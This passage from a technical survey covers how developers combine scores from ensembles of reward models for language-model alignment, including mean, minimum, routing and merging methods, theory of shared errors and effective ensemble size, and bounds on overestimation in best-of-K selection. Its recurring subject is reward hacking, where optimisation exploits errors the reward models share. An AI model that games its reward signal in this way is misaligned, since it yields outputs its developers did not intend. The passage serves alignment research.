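Once the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are on a common scale, a developer can apply the same rule to every prompt. Writing $\bar r$ for the mean, the main options are:

| Rule | Combined score or decision |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ |
| Weighted mean | $\sum_i w_i r_i$ |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ |
| Penalised mean | $\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$ |
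| Majority vote | Prefer the response that more than half of the models score higher |
| Unanimity | Keep a pair only if all models order it the same way |
| Log-sigmoid sum | $\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ |

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, minimum and penalised mean of the scores from five copies of a reward model trained with different random seeds. They point out that the mean does not protect against one model badly overestimating a response. The minimum does, as long as at least one other model scores that response accurately, and it has no setting to tune. The penalised mean needs a value for $\lambda$, and 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments, which a later section covers.

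The weights in a weighted mean can be fitted on a small labelled sample. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combined scores from four small language models on school mathematics problems, and fitted the weights on 200 questions with known answers. Each model scored an answer by its average log-probability per token. When Qwen2-1.5B wrote the candidate answers, choosing by the fitted weights gave 66.0 percent accuracy, compared with 56.0 percent for equal weights. When Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, wrote them, both weightings gave 84.3 percent. The size of the gain may not carry over to reward models, since the study used language models instead.

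In the Qwen2 case, the fitted weight was 35.0 for Phi-3.5-mini and −9.4 for Gemma-3-1B. A model can get a negative weight even if it generally scores correct answers higher than wrong ones. If a weak model shares some errors with a strong one, subtracting part of the weak model's score can cancel some of the error in the strong model's score.

A majority vote ignores the margins between scores, so one extreme score counts no more than any other. But majority votes on pairs can form a cycle. If three models rank three responses as abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Keeping only the pairs on which all the models agree avoids such cycles but discards data. Three independent models that are each right on 80 percent of pairs would all agree on 52 percent of them, and 98 percent of those labels would be correct. Real models share errors, so the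 labels kept would be less accurate than that, and the discarded pairs are likely to include many of the hard ones.

The log-sigmoid sum comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024). They first subtract a reference score for the prompt, which removes the prompt offset. For a Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the result is the probability that the response beats one with the reference score. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so the sum is high only if the response scores well under every model. This suits reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where being very helpful shouldn't make up for being harmful. The transform also flattens high scores. Raising a score from 3 points below the reference to 2 below adds 0.92 to the sum, while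 raising it from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.08.

### A worked example

Three reward models score responses a, b and c to one prompt, on a common scale:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.70 | −0.6 | 0.27 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

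The mean selects a, and so does a majority vote, because models 1 and 2 both rank it first. The minimum and the penalised mean select b, as does the log-sigmoid sum if every reference score is 0. A developer who trusts model 3 as a specialist would take c. A unanimity rule keeps nothing, because model 3 ranks the responses in the opposite order to the other two.

Each choice rests on a different view of where the errors come from. The mean is right if all three models measure the same quality with independent errors of similar size, in which case −0.6 is probably a chance error. A vote only requires each model to be right more often than not, whatever the size of its margins. Choosing b makes sense if overestimates are the main danger. Models 1 and 2 may then have overrated a because of some surface feature, and the low score is evidence of this. The penalised mean treats disagreement in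 either direction as a sign of error, and here a penalty above 0.12 changes the choice from a to b. Taking c requires outside knowledge, for example that the prompt asks for code, that model 3 is accurate on code, and that models 1 and 2 were trained on the same chat data and so share their errors.

A model's prompt offset can change what the cautious rules select. Suppose that model 3 has a different offset, making its scores all 2 points higher, at 1.4, 2.5 and 2.9. Its ranking hasn't changed, and the mean still selects a. But the minimum and the penalised mean now select a too. The lowest scores, which the minimum compares, are now 1.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.1 for c. Both rules compare the levels of different models' scores, and the offset makes that comparison arbitrary. Developers who use these rules on independently trained models should therefore centre each model's scores within the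 prompt first, or subtract a reference score.

### Merging the models

Running $k$ reward models takes $k$ times the compute of running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. It fine-tunes $k$ reward models from the same pretrained network with different settings, then averages their parameters into one network, $\bar\theta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\theta_i$, which scores each response once.

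Merging reward models by averaging their parameters works when they were fine-tuned from the same starting point, because such networks tend to stay close enough together that their average is also a good network. Averaging unrelated networks would produce a useless model. A Llama-based reward model therefore can't be merged with a Qwen-based one, so merging can't draw on the diversity of different base models. A merged model also gives only one score per response, so there aren't several scores from which to take a minimum or measure a spread to penalise.

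*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses a single network with three output layers, each trained to predict preferences, and takes the lowest of the three outputs as the score. It reports results similar to those of three full reward models, with much less compute. But all three outputs depend on the same internal representation of the response, so they will all miss anything that the representation leaves out.

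### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed rule gives a safety model's score the same weight on a request for a poison recipe as on an algebra problem. ArmoRM, which led RewardBench in 2024, adjusts the weight of each score to the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They built it in stages from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3.

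They froze that model's network and fitted a linear layer on top by regression, to predict 19 attribute ratings from eight datasets. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of the resulting scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated responses. Finally, they added a gate, a small network that takes the frozen model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights $g_i(x)$ that sum to 1. The final score is $\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y)$. They trained the gate on ten preference datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept everything else frozen.

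On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model it started from, with the largest gains on Chat Hard and Reasoning. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the gate, because the main results don't include a version with fixed weights, and ArmoRM's training also included rating data that wasn't used to train the original model.

All 19 scores are linear functions of the same internal state, so ArmoRM is more like one reward model with adjustable weights than an ensemble of 19. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models, notes that no single direction in ArmoRM's internal state represents "reward", because the weights change with the prompt. In data selection, combined scores for different prompts therefore measure different mixtures of attributes. Combined scores for responses to the same prompt are comparable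 because they use the same weights.

### Choosing one reward model at a time

Routing means choosing which reward model to use for each prompt or batch. It takes about as much compute as using one reward model, and because the same model scores both responses in a pair, differences in scale between models don't affect the comparison. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. A gambler who plays only the machine that looks best so far may miss a better one, but playing them all equally wastes money on the bad ones.

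Their experiments trained Llama-3-8B, with four models of about 7 billion parameters as the available scorers. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and average their internal representations in the language model into a single vector $c$.
2. For each reward model $k$, compute $c^\top\hat\theta_k+\alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$ and choose the model with the highest value. The first term predicts how well the model will do on such prompts. The second is a bonus for models with little experience of them.
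3. Sample 30 responses to each prompt, score them with the chosen reward model and form ten preference pairs per prompt.
4. Train the language model on the pairs with DPO, adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses for reasoning tasks.
5. Use the negative of the training loss as the payoff, and update $\hat\theta_k$ and $A_k$ for the chosen reward model.

Nguyen and colleagues compared LASeR with eight other ways of using the same reward models. The table gives accuracy averaged over StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge):

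| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reward model | 71.83 |
| One reward model throughout, average of the four | 73.62 |
| Mean of all four scores | 73.65 |
| Weighted mean, weights updated during training | 74.05 |
| Classifier trained on RewardBench chooses the model | 74.60 |
| Random model for each batch | 74.74 |
| The model with the best RewardBench score | 74.87 |
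| Models take turns in a set order | 74.95 |
| Pairs on which the models agree most | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 76.32 |

Averaging the four reward models' scores did no better than using one model picked at random, and worse than using the one ranked highest on the leaderboard. This may be partly because averaging is sensitive to differences in the models' absolute scores, as the researchers note. Their agreement method avoids this problem by counting how many models prefer each response. It sampled 100 pairs per prompt, kept the ten with the most agreement, and came within a point of LASeR. It also beat averaging by 1.8 points, but because it changes both the scale and the choice of pairs, this gain doesn't show how much normalising the scores alone would have helped.

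LASeR's advantage over averaging the scores looked larger on open-ended prompts from real users. With a correction for answer length, a GPT-4o judge preferred the LASeR-trained model's answers in 72.7 percent of comparisons with the model trained on averaged scores, but in only 56.3 percent of comparisons with the model trained using the single best reward model. Training with LASeR also took half as long as training on averaged scores on GSM8K.

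The choice of payoff is the questionable part of the method. A low training loss means that the language model easily learned to tell chosen from rejected responses, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model's rankings are informative and consistent. But consistent rankings can still be wrong. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would be very easy to learn from, and the bandit might favour it for that reason. The accuracy gains suggest that this did not happen on the reasoning tasks, where answers can be checked.

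Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, also object that LASeR chooses one reward model for a whole batch, although prompts in the batch may need different ones. They add that it can settle on a mediocre model too early and that it starts with no information about what each model is good at. Their alternative, BayesianRouter, chooses a model separately for each pair of responses and learns about the reward models before training begins.

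In the preparatory stage, every reward model labels a set of pairs for which the preferred response is already known, and the router records which models were right. A text encoder turns the prompt with each response into a vector, $e$ and $e'$, and the router uses $e+e'$ and $|e-e'|$ to build a single description $h$ of the pair. Swapping the responses changes neither quantity, so their order can't affect the router's choice. Each reward model $n$ also has a learned vector $E_n$, and its ability score for the pair is the inner product $\langle h,E_n\rangle$. Where one model was right and another wrong, a Bradley-Terry loss raises the first one's ability score above the other's, just as ordinary reward-model training raises the preferred response's score above the other response's. A second output predicts for each model separately whether it will be right, which lets the router learn from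 pairs where all the models agreed.

During DPO training, the router keeps a probability distribution over each reward model's vector, starting from the one it learned in preparation. It uses Thompson sampling to choose which reward model labels each new pair: it draws a random vector from every distribution, computes the predicted payoffs and picks the model with the highest one. A reward model with uncertain ability is sometimes chosen because of a high random draw, which gives the router feedback on that model. This happens less often as feedback narrows the model's distribution.

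Wu and Lu report that BayesianRouter beat single reward models, ensembles and LASeR on chat evaluations (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), GSM8K and MMLU. They tested it only with DPO. The preparatory stage depends on trusted labels, so any bias in them carries over into the router's estimates of which reward models are reliable. Routing would also need care in pooled selection, because scores from different reward models, on different scales, would be ranked in the same list.

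### Where aggregation goes wrong

Equal spread is also a poor goal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single language-model judge that scores a response separately on each criterion of a rubric. The gain $\Delta_k$ of criterion $k$ is the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average for those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. A plain average over $K$ criteria therefore gives some far more influence than others, even though their nominal weights are equal.

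The natural fix is to rescale each criterion so that all gains equal 1. The researchers did this with the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, and the rankings got worse. On the PointRubric dataset, the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30 to 70.26 percent. To see why, let $S_i$ be the number of criteria that response $i$ meets, $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if it meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, $\bar\Delta$ the average gain and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ the remaining error in the score. The difference between two responses' rewards is then exactly

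$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})$$

The first term is the signal that should decide the ranking, and the middle term is the effect of unequal gains. Rescaling sets the middle term to zero, but it also divides each criterion's error by its gain. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2 and errors of about 2 points each, rescaling changes the errors to about 0.1 and 1, so most of the noise comes from the second criterion, which the judge can hardly assess. The same should be true of an ensemble of reward models, where stretching the scores of a model that barely separates good responses from bad ones mostly amplifies its errors.

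Fan and colleagues propose clipping instead. For each prompt, their method sorts all the scores, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and moves any score outside the range between the two cluster medians to the nearer median. This prevents one extreme score on a single criterion from outweighing the rest. Clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings on PointRubric's training split from 75.30 to 77.22 percent with Mistral-7B as the judge, and from 84.89 to 85.37 percent with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. On the test split with Qwen, clipping did slightly worse than raw scores, at 81.00 percent compared with 81.57. Switching to the better judge helped more than any change in how the scores were combined. Clipping had a clearer benefit in reinforcement learning, where a Mistral model scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark with clipped rewards and 45.8 with raw ones, averaged over three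 runs.

One poor reward model can also make an ensemble worse. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs chosen by VQAScore alone gave both inpainting models slightly lower GPT-4 grades than no preference training. Removing VQAScore from the nine-model ensemble raised the grade from 87.6 to 89.0 for one inpainting model and from 83.1 to 83.7 for the other. Only the larger gain is much evidence of an improvement, because the smaller one is within the reported variation between evaluations.

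Weighting the members by how well each had done alone gave similar improvements, to 89.2 and 83.5. These results are harder to interpret because the weights came from GPT-4's grades and GPT-4 also graded the outcome. For the first inpainting model, the nine grades ranged only from 83.9 to 84.7, so weights proportional to them would be almost equal. A gain of 1.6 points from such a small change in the weights suggests that differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

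A reward model can be worth keeping for reasons other than accuracy. Yuan and colleagues had judged CLIPScore and Perception, two of the nine reward models, to be unreliable evaluators. But combining rank-based scores with a training objective adapted from CaPO strengthened biases that the reward models had in common, so they gave these two models extra weight to offset those biases.

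## Theory: which errors averaging removes

Averaging several reward models' scores shrinks the errors that differ from model to model and leaves the errors that all of them make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences mathematically. Once the scores are on a common scale, reward model $j$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ has four parts:

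$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_0(x,y)+e_j(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, and $b_j(x)$ is reward model $j$'s prompt offset. The shared error $e_0$ is the same for every reward model in the ensemble, and the individual error $e_j$ is specific to model $j$. Both errors average to zero over the language model's possible responses to the prompt, because any constant part is counted in the offset.

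Suppose every reward model gives an extra half point to answers with bullet points. If all the candidate answers to a prompt have bullet points, the half point is part of the offset and can't affect which answer wins. If only half of them do, the shared error is +0.25 for those and −0.25 for the rest, and a worse answer can win because of its layout.

### Effective ensemble size

Write $\varepsilon_j=e_0+e_j$ for a model's total error, and take $J$ models whose total errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

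$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\varepsilon)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If the shared and individual errors are independent, $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shared error and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ is the variance of each individual error. Averaging divides the individual variance by $J$ and does not change the shared variance.

With independent errors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective ensemble size is the number of independent models that would give the same variance as the actual, correlated ones:

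$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Four models with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as $4/2.5=1.6$ independent ones. Adding four more raises this to 1.8, and it cannot exceed $1/\rho=2$ however many models are added.

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.29 | 2.91 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2 |
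| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

The typical size of an error is its standard deviation, which falls more slowly than the variance. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the standard deviation by 21 percent, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 29 percent.

The same factor limits accuracy. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, where each model's log-odds for the correct answer follow a normal distribution across questions. If that distribution has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a single model is right 84.1 percent of the time. Averaging four independent models would raise this to 97.7 percent, but averaging four with a correlation of 0.5 raises it only to 89.7 percent. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 92.1 percent.

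Effective ensemble size compares an ensemble with its own members, so it does not measure their accuracy. Three excellent reward models with highly correlated errors can beat ten poor ones with nearly independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated an effective size of 2.18 for nine language-model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got about 3.5 for ten and warned that the figure does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

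When reward models differ in accuracy, their plain mean can be worse than the best of them. For example, if two models have error variances of 1 and 4 and an error correlation of 0.8, their mean has an error variance of 2.05, about twice that of the better model. The weights that minimise the variance are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights in this example are 1.33 and −0.33, which reduce the variance to 0.8. The negative weight cancels some of the error the two models share, which works only because their errors differ in size. Because the weights sum to 1, no weighted mean can reduce an error that every model makes by the same amount.

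### The case of independent reward models

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a language model trained to maximise the mean of $J$ reward models' scores, minus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from its starting point. They assume that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution, that all scores are bounded, and that for every response the average score over that distribution equals the true quality. Under these assumptions, they prove that as $J$ grows, the language model's performance approaches that of a model trained directly on true quality, with the gap shrinking at least as fast as $1/\sqrt J$.

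The proof has two steps. The first shows that the gap is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the mean score $\bar r$. The second expands the square of that error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar r-q\|^2=\frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\,\langle r_i-q,\;r_j-q\rangle=\frac{1}{J}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|r_1-q\|^2$$

The angle brackets stand for the product of two models' errors, averaged over responses. Independent errors with a mean of zero have an expected product of zero, so the terms with $i\neq j$ vanish. If the errors had a positive correlation $\rho$, those terms would add $\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\sigma^2$, and the bound would level off as $J$ grows instead of going to zero.

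Retraining one configuration with different random seeds produces independent draws from a distribution, but their average need not equal the true quality. If every copy learns the same surface cue from the preference data, that cue will still affect the mean of a thousand runs. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about numerical estimates by language models: if each estimate has an expected error of $b$, so does the average of any number of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, and their experiments don't test the ensemble theorem.

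The constant in the theorem can also be very large. For scores between −1 and 1, it includes a factor of up to $e^{2/\lambda}$, which is about 7.4 when $\lambda$ is 1 but about 485 million when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The theorem therefore gives a rate of improvement, but not a usable estimate of how many reward models a developer needs.

The same researchers describe how pairwise training can produce large errors within a prompt. Suppose that annotators compare step-by-step answers only with other step-by-step answers, and short answers only with other short ones. Adding $M$ to the score of every step-by-step answer and subtracting $M$ from the score of every short one then leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, however large $M$ is. Unlike a prompt offset, this shift can determine which kind of answer scores higher. Reward models trained on such data might each learn a different gap between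 the two kinds, in which case averaging helps, or a common base model might bias them all in the same direction.

### What disagreement measures

For a single response, disagreement is the same spread that the penalised mean penalises:

$$D=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2$$

True quality and shared error add the same amount to every score, so they cancel out of $r_j-\bar r$. If the models also have the same prompt offset, only individual error is left, and the expected disagreement is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(e_j)$. (If their offsets differ, the spread of the offsets adds to $D$, even though it says nothing about which response is better.) Here are two ensembles of four models, each model with a total error variance of 1:

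| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance of individual error | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| Error variance of the mean score | 0.925 | 0.325 |

The models' scores in ensemble A agree nine times as closely because the models have the same errors, but their mean score has almost three times the error variance.

An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 makes the relation exact for every single response. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to forecasts by language models, and for reward models it reads

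$$(\bar r-q)^2=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (r_j-q)^2-D$$

The squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, $D$. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood et al., 2023) points out that, since $D$ is never negative, the mean is never worse than the average member. It may well be worse than the best member.

If two responses have the same average member error, the mean score is more accurate for the one with more disagreement. Penalising the mean for disagreement therefore makes sense only if disagreement tends to occur where the members' errors are so much larger that the mean is also less accurate. That can happen, for instance when a response is unlike anything in the training data and none of the models can score it reliably, but the algebra gives no reason to expect it in general, so it has to be checked empirically.

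Disagreement might still help a developer choose which prompts to train on. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained two versions over three rounds of DPO, one on the prompts where the reward models disagreed most and the other on the same number of random prompts. The ensemble mean labelled the pairs for both. A reward model from outside the ensemble scored the first version higher with each of three random seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95 percent interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot is too small to settle whether the selection helps. They also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing examples to annotate by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

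### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

Since disagreement misses shared error, one might hope that some cleverer statistic would catch it. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any quantity $d(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, add it to true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$q'=q+d,\qquad e_0'=e_0-d$$

The sum of the two is unchanged, so every reward model gives every response the same score as before. Any statistic that a developer computes from the scores, however complex, is therefore also unchanged.

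The three responses from the worked example in the previous section show what this means in practice. The last two columns are two possible accounts of their true quality:

| Response | Scores of models 1, 2 and 3 | Mean score | Quality, first account | Quality, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5, 1.2, −0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| b | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

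The scores fit both accounts equally well. On the first, the mean score is exactly right and a is the best response. On the second, all three models overrate a by an extra 0.3 and underrate c by the same amount, so the mean ranks the responses in reverse order.

Correlations between scores are ambiguous in the same way. Two reward models' scores may rise and fall together because both reward good responses or because both reward the same irrelevant feature. The $\rho$ in the formula for effective ensemble size is a correlation between errors, so calculating it requires some measure of true quality.

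One way round the problem is to make assumptions about the form of the shared error. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model the scores of several language-model judges as the result of hidden factors, one for true quality and others for shared influences. They prove that their method can recover quality without reference labels when these factors have a suitable structure. This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's result, which allows shared error to take any form. But a developer who uses such a method needs a reason beyond the scores to believe its assumptions.

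The alternative is an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings, an exact check of a mathematical answer, or a reward model that isn't in the ensemble. These have errors too. Suppose the outside measure is $q+\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the models' errors. Subtracting the measure from each score subtracts the same $\eta$ every time, which adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance. Noise in the outside measure therefore looks the same as an error that all the reward models share.

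In a simulation with four models, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the true error variance of the mean was 0.625. When Afrin and Shihab measured it against a yardstick with a noise variance of 1, they got 1.626. At that noise level, an effective ensemble size of 1.6 would appear to be only 1.2.

Using two outside measures can cancel the noise if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. The researchers compute the reward models' errors against each measure and take the covariance between the two sets of results. In the simulation, this gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level. Real measures may not meet these conditions. Two reward models from different families, both outside the ensemble, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, which make up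 much of ordinary chat data, the two would often lead to opposite conclusions about the same ensemble.

### Picking the best of K candidates

The variance of the mean describes its error on a typical response. But selection takes the response with the highest score, which can come from high quality or from a large overestimate. The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates.

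Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for a developer who samples $K$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Their main assumption is that the mean's error is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with some variance $v$. The expected overestimate of the selected response, beyond the average prompt offset, is then at most

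$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

and the expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the $K$ responses, is at most twice that. The logarithm is natural. The second bound follows from the definition of the winner. If response $s$ has the highest mean score and response $t$ the highest quality, then $q_s+\bar\varepsilon_s\ge q_t+\bar\varepsilon_t$, and so $q_t-q_s\le\bar\varepsilon_s-\bar\varepsilon_t$. The loss of quality can't exceed the gap between the two errors. The offset is the same on both sides and cancels.

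For four models with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 0.625 if the errors are normal. The bound on the overestimate is then 1.32 with 4 candidates, 2.08 with 32 and 2.94 with 1,024. By this measure, choosing from 32 responses with the ensemble carries the same risk as choosing from about 9 with a single model. If the four models' errors were independent, a developer could choose from far more than 32 responses at that risk.

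These are upper bounds, and selection usually does better than they imply. In simulations with normally distributed errors over 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average overestimate was at most 56 percent of its bound, and the average loss of quality was at most 12 percent of its bound. The square-root growth is exact only for the largest error among candidates with independent normal errors, and only when $K$ is large.

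The guarantee also requires each new candidate's error to average zero and be sub-Gaussian, given everything seen so far. Under this condition, the errors of different candidates may depend on one another, and the search may adapt to earlier scores. Repeated training against the ensemble can break the condition, because it moves the language model towards responses that the reward models overrate.

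*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a bound on the best-of-n reward that grows faster with the number of candidates, $n$, when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The bound grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for a normal distribution and smaller for heavier tails. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 doubles the logarithm, so it multiplies the bound by 1.4 when $\theta$ is 2, by 2 when it is 1, and by 4 when it is 0.5.

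*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the true quality of the highest-scoring response as the number of candidates grows without limit, for a single score whose error is independent of a bounded true quality. With normal errors, the selected response approaches the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, quality rises to a plateau below the maximum. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen response, because the selected response is then the one with the largest error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa and colleagues, 2024) had already made the same distinction between light and heavy tails for quality with no upper limit.

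Normally distributed errors can also mislead selection if they vary more for bad responses than for good ones. Gui and colleagues show that the highest scores can then go mostly to bad responses, and selecting from many candidates can be worse than choosing at random. One simulated reward model that failed with many candidates still ranked 82.8 percent of pairs correctly, so ordinary pairwise accuracy would not have revealed this failure. On real responses to tasks with checkable answers, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

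### The audit on school mathematics

Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible ensembles of five public reward models, from single models to the full set. Three are DeBERTa models from the OpenAssistant project, and the other two build on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and an exact check of the final answer served as the measure of true quality. The researchers used 200 problems for fitting and calibration and the other 120 for the test.

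With all 32 candidates, the five-model mean chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8), or about three more problems out of 120. The evidence for lower score inflation is stronger. With the prompt offset removed, the ensemble overestimated its chosen answer by 0.107 less than single models did (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Testing every subset matters because comparing one model with one larger ensemble can't separate the effect of size from the quality of the models added.

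They also compared six ways of using the five models:

| Rule | Correct answer chosen | Problems out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on the calibration problems | 7.5% | 9 |
| *CARE* | 9.2% | 11 |
| Plain mean | 10.0% | 12 |
| Minimum | 10.8% | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% | 13 |
| Weights that minimise error variance | 10.8% | 13 |

No rule differed reliably from the plain mean, and the three that did slightly better each gained only one problem. On score inflation, the best single model was clearly worse than the mean, by 0.104. Every alternative except minimum-variance weighting inflated scores more than the mean, including the minimum and the disagreement penalty, which are supposed to be the cautious rules.

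The test had little power to separate the rules. Only about 3 percent of SmolLM2's answers were correct, and 59 percent of the problems had no correct answer among the 32, so no rule could succeed on them. A perfect selector would have scored about 37 percent on the test problems. The five models picked out correct answers better than chance but missed most of them. These results come from one task and one weak generator, and a stronger language model, or prompts without checkable answers, could give a different ranking.

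In a separate audit, the researchers estimated effective ensemble size, this time measuring quality with a Llama-based reward model outside the ensemble. Four models from three families had an effective size of 1.56 on answers from SmolLM2 and 1.49 on answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pairs of DeBERTa models had effective sizes between 1.09 and 1.16. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the four-model ensemble reduced overestimation of the chosen answers by 33 to 46 percent, but reduced the loss of quality relative to the best candidate by only 10 to 16 percent.

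The effective size of about 1.5 is uncertain. Noise in the Llama-based model's scores would look like shared error and make the figure too low, but any mistakes that model shares with the whole ensemble would cancel when its score is subtracted, making the figure too high. The audit also tried only a few combinations of models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from mixing model families.

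Finally, Afrin and Shihab tried to turn their theory into a guarantee that doesn't require normal or sub-Gaussian errors. They take two random answers to the same problem and subtract the difference in quality from the difference in scores, which removes the offset. Repeating this for many problems, with two outside measures of quality, gives an estimate of the error variance. Adding a safety margin for chance gives an upper limit on the variance, which they use to calculate a limit on how far selection can go wrong.

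With 80 pairs of answers, the median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the safety margin was 0.61. The resulting limit was correct, but in all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and number of candidates it was no tighter than the range of the scale. The researchers calculated that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

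## Experiments that optimise against an ensemble

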